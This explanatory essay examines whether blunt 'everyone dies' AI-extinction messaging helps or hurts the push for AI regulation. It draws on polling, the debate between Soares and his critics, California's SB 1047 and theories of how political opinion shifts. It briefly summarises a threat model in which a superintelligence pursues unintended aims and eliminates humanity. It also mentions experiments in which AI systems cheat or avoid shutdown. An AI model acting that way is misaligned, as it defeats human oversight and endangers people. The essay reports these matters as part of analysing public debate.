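# Whether absolutist extinction messaging helps or harms the case for AI regulation

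## The message, the campaign behind it and what counts as helping

Absolutist extinction messaging is the public claim, made without probabilities or qualifications, that advanced AI will kill everyone unless somebody stops it. The best-known example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People who want governments to regulate AI disagree about whether such messages help their cause. Some think a stark claim widens the range of what politicians can safely say and makes a modest rule look reasonable beside a demand for a ban. Others think it discredits moderates, puts off AI researchers and gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the subject.

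Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, in 2000, and Soares is its president. For most of its history MIRI did technical research on how to keep very capable AI under control. Its leaders came to think this research would not be ready in time, and they now campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. They want the halt to be international because their argument applies to anyone who builds superintelligence, whatever the company or country, and a ban in the United States alone would only move the work elsewhere.

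### A conditional without a date

In the book's account, engineers train a modern AI system rather than write its aims into it line by line. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system would pursue if it became far more capable than the people who trained it. Yudkowsky and Soares think its aims would almost certainly differ from the ones its makers intended. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would have no use for people and could get rid of them, and that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

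The book's title is a conditional, and its condition is narrower than it looks because it covers only superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Someone who expects development to halt, or expects a new method to give engineers real control over a system's aims, can accept the whole argument and still expect to survive. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares writes of the AI companies, "If they get there, everyone dies." He is much more careful about timing. He reports the forecast by heads of AI companies that AI could outperform human researchers within one to four years, says he hopes they are wrong but does not know that they are, and calls time "plausibly" short.

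The book leaves open when superintelligence will be built, but not what would follow. A year without disaster therefore doesn't count against its claim. But nothing short of building a superintelligence could settle the matter, so listeners have to rely on the argument or on their trust in the people making it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a different kind of extinction warning, a one-sentence statement that many leading AI researchers and company heads signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023). The statement includes no law and no account of how AI would kill anyone. It also gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people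 who put it at 99% can both sign it.

Many Americans appear to have agreed with the statement without thinking extinction was likely. In a survey of 2,407 American adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed, while the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was around 1% (the median was 15%). Among those who disagreed, 36% thought that other problems mattered more, while only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

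Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 in order to speak freely about AI risk, gives a number. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports his odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%. It is tempting to set that figure against the book's implied 100%, but they measure different things. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence by present methods) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built).

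Yudkowsky and Soares put the second factor close to 1 and do not state the first. Hinton's odds of 10% to 20% are for the left-hand side. A reader who accepted every page of the book, but thought there was an 85% chance that governments would stop the race or that engineers would find better methods, would arrive at 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range. Hinton may not reason this way, but a listener cannot tell from the two slogans how far apart the speakers are. The listener does notice that "everyone dies" leaves no room for a future without catastrophe, while Hinton's odds leave most of the probability for one and raise the question of what a reduction in risk is worth.

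### Four ways for a message to be extreme

Messages and the campaigns behind them differ in at least four ways that can vary independently, though arguments over whether a message is too extreme usually assume a single scale. The subject may be extinction or nearer harms such as job loss, damage to children and misinformation. The speaker's certainty may range from a flat statement to a stated probability. The demand may be a ban or guardrails such as safety tests and disclosure. The tactics may range from books and lobbying to disruption and property damage.

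The Center for AI Safety's statement shows how far these can come apart. Its subject is as extreme as a subject can be. On certainty it is mild, since it speaks only of a risk. It demands no more than that the world treat the matter as a priority, and the tactic was to collect signatures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is extreme in its subject, its certainty and its demand, and yet its tactics are thoroughly conventional. Soares describes talking to elected officials since mid-2023, sitting through Washington dinners and sending advance copies to former national security officials. (He does so bluntly because he thinks that candour persuades and that softened messages backfire.)

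People can also pursue an extreme demand through ordinary legislation. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence outright and to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules. Conversely, protesters could use disruptive tactics to make a modest demand about a nearer harm, for example by blocking the road to a data centre over their electricity bills.

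This distinction affects which evidence is relevant. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for cases where a movement's extreme wing changes support for its moderate wing, but findings about protesters who break the law may not apply to authors who publish a book. Similarly, an experiment that compares a warning about extinction with a warning about jobs varies the subject, so it cannot show whether the same extinction warning would have done better with a probability in it. Testing an objection to absolutism itself, rather than to talk of extinction in general, requires a comparison in which only the certainty changes.

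### What "helps" could mean

A message might help the case for regulation by changing any of these:

- belief in the risk, that is, whether people think extinction from AI is possible or likely;
- salience, which is how high AI ranks among the problems people think important, as distinct from what they answer when a pollster brings it up;
- support for a specific rule, such as independent safety standards or a ban on superintelligence;
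- willingness to act, by voting on the issue, writing to a representative, giving money or marching;
- adoption by politicians and experts, who may repeat the claim, sponsor a bill or lend their names.

Persuading voters that AI is likely to cause extinction may not make them treat it as a priority, and most who already believe it do not. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters did both, and about 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely. Rounding makes these figures rough, but they suggest that most of the few voters who prioritized AI did so for other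 reasons. A campaign could therefore convince many more people that extinction is likely and hardly change how anyone votes.

A message can improve one outcome while worsening another. A person who becomes convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone may also conclude that nothing can be done, and so become less willing to act. Or they may lose interest in moderate rules, because if present methods lead to extinction, a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans looks like a distraction. Soares writes that the remedies for superintelligence are quite different from those for deepfakes or for terrorists with a chatbot, though he allows some overlap. A reader persuaded by the book might well support a ban more and a disclosure law less, and whether that counts as help depends on which of the two a campaigner is trying to pass.

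People can also take the proposal seriously without sharing the belief. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in an endorsement of the book that he doubts AI is on course to cause human extinction. He conceded that this might be a failure of imagination, and said the book's proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration". Soares selected the endorsement, among several others, for the book's website, so it is not evidence of how officials in general reacted.

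Averages can also hide a split between parties. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Overall belief in the danger can rise while the issue becomes partisan, which would make a law harder to pass in a divided Congress.

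### American opinion in late 2026

The public is already uneasy about AI, so any effect of the message has to be measured against that baseline. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

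The most quoted figure on extinction itself is 73%. It comes from a Quinnipiac University poll in September that asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair as long as "a risk" includes a very small one, because a person can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a one in a hundred chance of happening. The poll in The Argument, which asked about likelihood, got 27%.

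A threat to survival can also come from people using AI, not only from a machine that acts on its own, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In the same survey, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Support for guardrails is close to a consensus. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Support for a halt depends on how the pollster asks. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said that they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise shows a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Yet Common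 Dreams reports that when the polling firm Data for Progress put the Sanders and Casar proposal to likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with it. The most likely explanation is that many people will accept a pause when asked about one directly but prefer something milder when they have a choice. The question with several options is therefore the better guide to where the public stands between a ban and guardrails.

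Far fewer people treat AI as a voting priority than worry about it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. That 35% is far above the 6% in The Argument's poll, probably mostly because voters in that poll could pick only two issues. The order of priorities is clear, though. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list.

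None of these figures shows what made people worry, and the timing suggests that the book deserves little credit. A majority already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, two years before the book was published, and Rethink Priorities estimated that same year that 51% of Americans would support a temporary pause on some AI development. The loud warnings of September 2026 also had little effect on general attitudes. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post, viewed more than 100 million times, that accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the share at 63% in February, one point below AP-NORC's figure for late September. The two pollsters offered slightly different answer options, so the match is approximate.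 Quinnipiac compared its own results from March and September and found little change in the share of people who expect AI to do them more harm than good.

There are plenty of rival causes. Lichtenberg points out that well-known researchers gave much the same warnings in 2023 and 2024 with far less effect, and attributes the difference largely to a backlash against data centres. In one survey, 77% of respondents were worried about electricity rates. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose first worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A poll on the pace of AI would count his answer of "too fast" the same as one from a reader convinced by Yudkowsky.

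## Speaking openly: the argument that candour persuades and softened messages backfire

A campaigner who wanted that truck driver's support for a law could talk to him about self-driving trucks and never mention extinction. Many people who worry about superintelligence have done the same with politicians, talking instead about job losses, terrorists using chatbots or data centres' water use. MIRI thinks this is a mistake, and Soares gives four reasons on the book's website.

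He argues that people notice insincerity. Someone who privately regards bioterrorism as a side issue will make slightly inconsistent arguments about it, and the listener will attribute this to confusion or dishonesty. He also thinks hiding the main concern is unnecessary, because in his experience officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes. A law against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and there may be too little time to spend years moving people from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

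Only the claims about insincerity and reception are about persuasion, and an experiment could in principle refute them. The points about remedies and time are about what a campaign needs to achieve. If those points are right, a milder campaign could win every law it asked for and still leave superintelligence unregulated, but that is no reason to expect a blunt campaign to win. Soares says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politicking.

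In laboratory experiments, people are usually only a little better than chance at telling lies from truths. But Soares's point about insincerity requires listeners to notice that a speaker's alarm is out of proportion to the problem under discussion, not to read faces. A well-informed congressional aide might well notice this in an hour's meeting, but a voter who sees a thirty-second advertisement probably would not.

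Honesty also has value apart from its effects, and people who think hiding a belief is wrong in itself don't need evidence that candour persuades. But this is a reason to use the absolutist message only for those who believe it. An advocate who sincerely worries about jobs can talk about jobs without deceiving anyone, and one who puts the chance of extinction at one in four would be dishonest to announce that everyone will die.

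### The dinner and the endorsements

The evidence that candour is well received comes mostly from Soares's dealings with officials and other prominent people. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong a few months before the book came out, describes a dinner he attended with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

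The guests had clearly misjudged their listener, and a blunter opening would have done them no harm. But the official already held his view before anyone at the table spoke candidly, so the story doesn't show candour changing a mind. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, made a similar point in the comments, arguing that the anecdote is evidence about which beliefs go over well but little evidence about how to express them. Soares himself reports another doubt people have raised with him, that elected officials may only be repeating what they think their supporters want to hear.

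The endorsements for the book are better evidence, because Soares explains how he and Yudkowsky gathered them. He thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, General Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh cited lack of time. People they could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, were mostly enthusiastic too. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, although some of the officials praised the book in private.

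Six out of seven is an impressive rate for a book with that title. One of the friends who had helped draft an AI bill told Soares that the endorsements were slightly breaking their model of the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can hold without serious political cost. But the endorsers had little to lose. All six security figures quoted on the book's website had left the government posts it lists for them. When Soares wrote his post, none of the members of Congress who liked the book were willing to say so publicly. Their silence matters more for regulation than the praise of former officials, because a bill needs public votes.

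No one sent the same readers a hedged version of the book for comparison, either. That comparison matters in the case of Shanahan, who took the book's proposals seriously without sharing its prediction. He called for "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes", supplying his own hedge by treating extinction as the worst case when the book had presented it as the expected result. His response supports bluntness, because it suggests that an unhedged claim can move people without convincing them. But a book about guarding against the worst case might also have moved him just as far, without giving him anything to doubt.

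Shlegeris instead attributes the warmer reception in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI, which have made people more receptive to the arguments and readier to admit their sympathy. Soares accepts that this played some part, but points out that congressional staff were already receiving him well in the summer of 2023. He thinks experiments in which AI systems cheat or avoid shutdown mattered at least as much, and credits the blunt people who took them to Congress. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI systems were improving over the same months that people were speaking more openly.

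### Unashamed, frank and certain

In *A case for courage*, Soares also argues that listeners are likely to copy a speaker's attitude to the belief that AI will kill everyone, treating it as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it and as a serious threat if the speaker plainly does so. This is plausible, especially for listeners who cannot judge the technical argument and have to rely on other signs of whether the view is respectable. One commenter reported that talking about the danger with embarrassment had almost never gone well, and had come across as showing off cleverness when the aim was to express concern.

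Another commenter, who disagreed with Soares on much else, strongly endorsed this advice but did not accept the book's thesis. The commenter wrote that people should work out which position they can state without embarrassment, and that it might only be that the existential threat is real and society should do more about it. Soares's example sentences are compatible with this. In one, he calls the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky" and says humanity should not be running it. In another, which begins "On my model", he names AI as the listener's most likely cause of death. He does not say in either that everyone will die. Soares also says that by courage he means the content of what people say and not their tone, and he concedes that apparent arrogance or overconfidence can provoke a backlash. His case for courage is therefore a weaker defence of absolutist messaging than it first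 appears, since a speaker could follow all his advice and still give a probability.

Shlegeris agreed that it helps to seem at ease with one's own beliefs, but objected to treating them as obvious when the audience does not find them so. He thought listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and lose the chance to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to pretend their beliefs are obvious, and that it is kind and usually helpful to keep the listener's beliefs in mind.

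Another commenter thought the two men were discussing different qualities and proposed the name "frank futuristicness" for the one Soares cared about. A person can be frank without being confident, for example by saying that they are unsure but see a 50% chance of a disastrous superintelligence unless development pauses. The reverse is to insist that AI needs testing as vaccines do, but refuse to say what might go wrong for fear of sounding like science fiction. The commenter thought that most people were well short of the best level of frankness, but that too much of it, such as talk of nanobots turning the universe into paperclips, would sound a bit crazy.

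Soares and his critics agree that one way of softening the message is harmful. Advocates sometimes tell people to care about AI even if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, because the stakes are so large. A commenter warned that people constantly hear arguments like this for all sorts of causes and have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed, and added that advocates who think the danger is substantial should not fall back on a tiny probability. The lesson seems to be that advocates should state the probability they actually believe. Experiments can separately test how a stated probability affects a listener's trust.

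The commenters were more divided over what someone who considers the risk moderate can honestly demand. Soares worries that when an official asks how bad things look, advocates dwell on whether the risk is 25% or 90% and convey only uncertainty. He would rather they said the situation is ridiculous and should stop. A commenter replied that people who put the risk at 25% cannot honestly say this without specifying what kind of stop they want, because many kinds would make matters worse. The commenter compared them to leftists in Iran who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime and were right about the regime, but did not foresee how much would depend on how it ended.

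The probability someone assigns to catastrophe can change which laws they should support. Suppose a badly designed halt would drive AI development towards careless builders and leave a 50% chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the danger of the present course at 90% should welcome that halt, but someone who puts it at 25% should oppose it, since it would double the risk. This holds even if both describe the companies' recklessness in identical words. The commenter conceded that people with moderate estimates often err in the other direction, by dwelling on the difficulties of a halt and never mentioning that they wish the race would stop.

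### Would a franker SB 1047 have done better?

The sharpest disagreement in the comments concerned SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener put forward in California in 2024 that would have forced AI companies to take some precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares had advised friends among the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. He summarised the bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, but *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) objected to mandatory shutdowns, extensive reporting and a liability that only big companies with well-funded lawyers could bear.

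One of the drafters concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz described AI regulation as an obstacle in a race with China, and J.D. Vance as a way for established companies to keep out new ones. Neither seemed to be thinking about extinction. Soares blamed the bill's mildness. He reasoned that people who believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the request looked "fishy" and politicians assumed a more familiar motive.

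Soares admits that each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it cannot settle the matter. The writing of the bill's opponents is more informative. From the New World's *The endgame of California's anti AI*, an attack on SB 1047, blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction. It alleged that these billionaires paid the salaries of a co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety. At least some opponents, then, knew what the bill's backers feared and fought it for that reason. This counts against Soares's diagnosis, but also against softening, because keeping extinction in the background did not prevent an attack on those grounds.

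The same article quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She complained that the bill had little evidence behind it, would hurt open-source developers, used arbitrary thresholds and dealt with dangers that were the federal government's responsibility. Open talk of extinction would have answered none of these objections, and would probably have strengthened the one about evidence.

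Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. He argued that the AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it, and who he thinks probably persuaded Newsom, surely would not have. A more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly built around the extinction threat, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He now has no firm view on whether that bill would have passed. He recalls telling the drafters at the time that it was less likely to pass, but warns that this memory could be hindsight.

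Soares and Shlegeris hold similar views on the vote itself, but they disagree about whether a bill can be worth proposing even if it fails. Soares thinks politicians would at least have learned what the problem was from a doomed bill about extinction, whereas SB 1047 gave them the impression that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of the regulation he wants. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues for accepting imperfect laws. It predicts that if bills like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act fail, the likely result is worse law or none.

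Later events favour the drafter who thought that a weaker bill might have succeeded. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are both milder than SB 1047, and both became law. The comparison is imperfect because AI had become a much bigger political subject in the meantime. Neither law would prevent a company from building a superintelligence, so their passage does not answer Soares's point about remedies. A commenter on *lc's shortform*, a LessWrong thread from 2026, extends that point to accidents. The commenter expects governments to respond to a serious AI incident by regulating cybersecurity rather than loss of control over AI, unless somebody has explained extinction risk beforehand.

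Soares's argument about fishy requests can be taken further than he takes it. If a modest bill suggests a lack of conviction, modest language about the people who build AI might too. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on *A case for courage*, drew this conclusion and urged campaigners to call AI developers evil, because the public would otherwise assume that the threat was not real. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such talk, which by then included comparisons with Nazis, did not make him want to engage with the people using it. Soares steered the thread away from whether AI company staff are evil, but he agreed it was fair to ask whether someone who privately thinks they are, and keeps quiet out of social discomfort, is failing to show courage.

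### Recruiting on other issues first

The most direct test of the softer approach came from inside PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. One of its organisers explained in the same comments that they had once hoped to persuade people to support a pause for any reason, then bring them round to concern about extinction, much as vegans who give up meat for the environment come to care about animals. This proved harder than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The PauseAI organiser spent about a year thinking it over and is still not sure why these efforts failed, but now wants extinction at the front of everything the group does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety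 commitments from an international summit in Seoul, it raised extinction in its signs, its speeches and even a comic sketch.

This is worth more than an opinion because the organiser tried the approach and changed their mind. But PauseAI may have been the wrong group to approach artists, and the organiser gives no figures for how well recruitment works when extinction comes first. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, another PauseAI volunteer estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances, even though the group keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. Nearer harms apparently do attract people, whether or not the group advertises them.

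Others think a speaker need not choose. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC* recommends stating the existential stakes in terms the listener can follow, showing how one's proposals fit the listener's nearer concerns, and then listening. Soares himself suggests something similar. His imagined advocate tells a senator what they believe, offers to explain why at any time, and proposes to work together in the meantime where their interests overlap. The advocate can then be honest about extinction and still work with the senator on a modest bill.

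A commenter on his post described two ways for the cause to fail. Advocates could speak boldly, attract ridicule and powerful enemies, and lose the argument, or they could collect impressive endorsements while busy politicians never debate the issue. The commenter thought boldness was a good trade for now because it makes the second failure less likely, though it makes the first more likely.

An adviser who briefs ministers' staff and senior civil servants in Europe thinks that the second failure is happening and that the debate over framing is largely irrelevant. The adviser estimates that only about 2% of the policymakers they deal with have heard enough about the danger to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss it. The remaining 88%, some of them in important AI governance posts, have never discussed it at all. These are one person's impressions,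 and wording may still affect who gets a second meeting. But if they are even roughly right, the book's message has neither persuaded nor put off most European policymakers. The adviser could think of only one who had brought up the book, the British peer Tim Clement-Jones, and he was probably already sympathetic.

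## How repeated extreme claims change what politicians are willing to say

Even a claim that persuades few officials could change what they are willing to say, if they hear it so often that repeating it no longer seems risky. Campaigners usually call this moving the Overton window. Joseph Overton, who came up with the idea, had a slower process in mind than the popular version, in which stating an extreme position pulls the centre towards it, so that politicians can safely hold a view that would once have embarrassed them.

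### What Overton proposed

Overton worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, in the 1990s, and prospective donors kept asking him why they should fund an organisation that could not pass laws. According to the Center, he answered that politicians can only pass what is popular, or what they think is popular. A think tank that changes what the public accepts therefore changes what politicians can do.

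Lehman (2009), a colleague who turned Overton's idea into a presentation after Overton died, orders all the possible policies on a subject from the least government intervention to the most. For AI, the order might run from no rules, through disclosure and safety tests, to a ban on superintelligence. The window is the range of neighbouring policies that are politically acceptable, and a politician who supports anything outside it risks losing the next election. Politicians can move the window but rarely do, Lehman wrote, correcting the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had said that they move it. Usually society changes first, politics follows and policy comes last.

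The popular version of the Overton window owes much to a thriller Beck published in 2010. According to The New Republic, a character in the book explains that his side puts "a false extreme at both ends" to make the middle look moderate. This works by contrast, and nobody has to believe the extreme position. Overton thought it more effective to argue for an "unthinkable" policy than for a small change to an accepted one. But he wanted advocates to argue well enough to start an informed discussion, after which people might accept the policy itself. Lehman similarly says in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that no single mechanism moves the window, but that moving it always involves persuading the public. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares are following Overton rather than Beck's character, because they want the ban they ask for and spend a book arguing for it.

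The Overton window is an imperfect fit for extinction claims because it describes a range of policies, and extinction is a prediction. A senator can become willing to say that AI might kill everyone without becoming willing to vote for more than a narrow bill.

Politicians can also misjudge where the Overton window is, and Lehman concedes that its edges are a matter of judgement. About half of Americans would already have supported a pause on some AI development in 2023. If the window is whatever voters will accept, a pause was close to its edge three years before Congress showed much interest. In 2026, politicians' estimate of public opinion may have changed more than public opinion itself. The New Republic makes a similar point in its main complaint about the theory, which is that talk of the window credits a handful of activists with changes that begin with voters. It argues that Donald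 Trump in 2016 was appealing to people who already wanted what he proposed.

### Familiarity, silence and cascades

Repetition could work by making a claim familiar, since people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true once they have encountered it several times. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss this effect in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) and conclude that one person's restatements can partly substitute for endorsements by other people. This gives campaigners a reason to repeat their claims but not to express certainty, because "AI could kill everyone" would become familiar in the same way as "AI will kill everyone". Repetition may also fail to persuade a senator who hears the rebuttal as often as the claim.

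Alternatively, many politicians may already believe the claim and be hiding it. Kuran uses "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting what one wants, and "knowledge falsification" for publicly misrepresenting what one believes. He and Sunstein give an example that carries over easily to AI. Suppose global warming is a serious problem, but people who say so loudly "get treated as fanatics". Those who privately agree keep quiet, so each of them sees few allies, and the silence continues even though many would like to end it. Activists who are willing to look like fanatics can break it. Soares's account of members of Congress who praised his book in private but would not do so publicly is consistent with this explanation.

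A simple model of the kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 shows why politicians' silence about a fear they share can end abruptly. In this example, ten senators all privately fear superintelligence. One will speak regardless of what the others do, the next will speak once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second senator is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, only the first senator speaks, and the press reports a lone eccentric, even though the senators' private beliefs haven't changed.

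An absolutist campaigner could start this process. But a senator deciding whether it is safe to speak probably looks at whether other senators, or at least other respectable people, have spoken, and an author who has predicted the end of the world for years may not count at all. The campaigner could also make politicians more cautious, if anyone who mentions extinction risks being associated with the campaigner's more extreme views. So preference falsification can support either side of the dispute over absolutist messaging, depending on whether the campaigner makes politicians more or less willing to speak.

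Kuran and Sunstein come closest to defending unhedged claims when they suggest that five people who insist on something with great confidence may exert more pressure than fifty who express mild concern. This is an illustration, not a finding, and the pressure they have in mind comes from the fear of disapproval. A senator has little to fear from MIRI's disapproval. The same confidence from donors, constituents or the staff of a large AI company would be harder to ignore.

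Kuran and Sunstein mainly study the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible largely because people keep repeating it. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. Some listeners who know little about it take the talk as evidence and pass it on. Others pass it on because agreement has become the respectable position. The danger then comes to mind more easily for everyone, while people with doubts hear fewer doubts from others and start to abandon their own.

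Kuran and Sunstein's leading example of a cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump, where they think the alarm of the late 1970s went far beyond the scientific evidence. But a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. They say that such campaigns sometimes force attention to neglected problems, and that the same process can also suppress concern about a very serious danger. Suppression of this kind may explain why, for years, few politicians would discuss extinction from AI. How much politicians discuss the risk, then or now, is weak evidence about whether superintelligence would kill people.

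Kuran and Sunstein also expect that cascades can spread through one group without reaching another that trusts different sources. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) put more weight on such divisions in *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein's work on risk. They argue that fights over regulating a risk are partly fights between cultural outlooks. YouGov found concern rising only among liberals, which looks more like a cascade within one camp than a national one.

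### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". He was describing knowledge falsification, which his jobs at the two companies had put him in a position to see.

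Coxon's extinction warning, the most widely read of 2026, was extreme in its subject and frank in its language, but it was not absolutist. Coxon hedged the claim with "could", and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic research lead who publicly backed him, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes Coxon as calling the word doom "kind of silly".

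Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune, compares Coxon's warning with those of two researchers who resigned earlier. Jan Leike's thread on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article, so the numbers are worth checking.

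Two sources support the figure for Coxon. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people by the next day, though X counts views, and one person can account for several. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million by 13 September and calculated that this was 28 times Leike's total. That implies about 6 million views for Leike, which matches Fortune's figure.

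Lichtenberg's figure of 1 million for Sharma's audience is too low because it covers only the first 48 hours. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million. By that count, Coxon's audience was still about 24 times the size of Sharma's, though not the hundred times or more that Fortune's figures suggest.

Lichtenberg overstates the likeness when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. In the line he quotes, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but attributed the peril to several crises at once. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone and gave a date. Because the three messages differed, some of the difference in their reach may be due to what Coxon said rather than to a change in the audience.

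Politicians reacted quickly. Rozen reported for Reuters that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom engage with the subject. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Democratic Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for AI policy, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Cruz had also used the word "catastrophic" about AI in 2025, but he was referring to losing the race to China, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

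Cruz's proposals changed less than his language. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Cruz was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Those risks do not include an AI that pursues its own aims, which is what worried Coxon. Coxon did not prompt the bill, though he may have hurried it along. Gold describes a bill that was already in the works, and Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". LaCasse, writing for a privacy professionals' association, cites Gold but describes the bill as motivated largely by Coxon's resignation.

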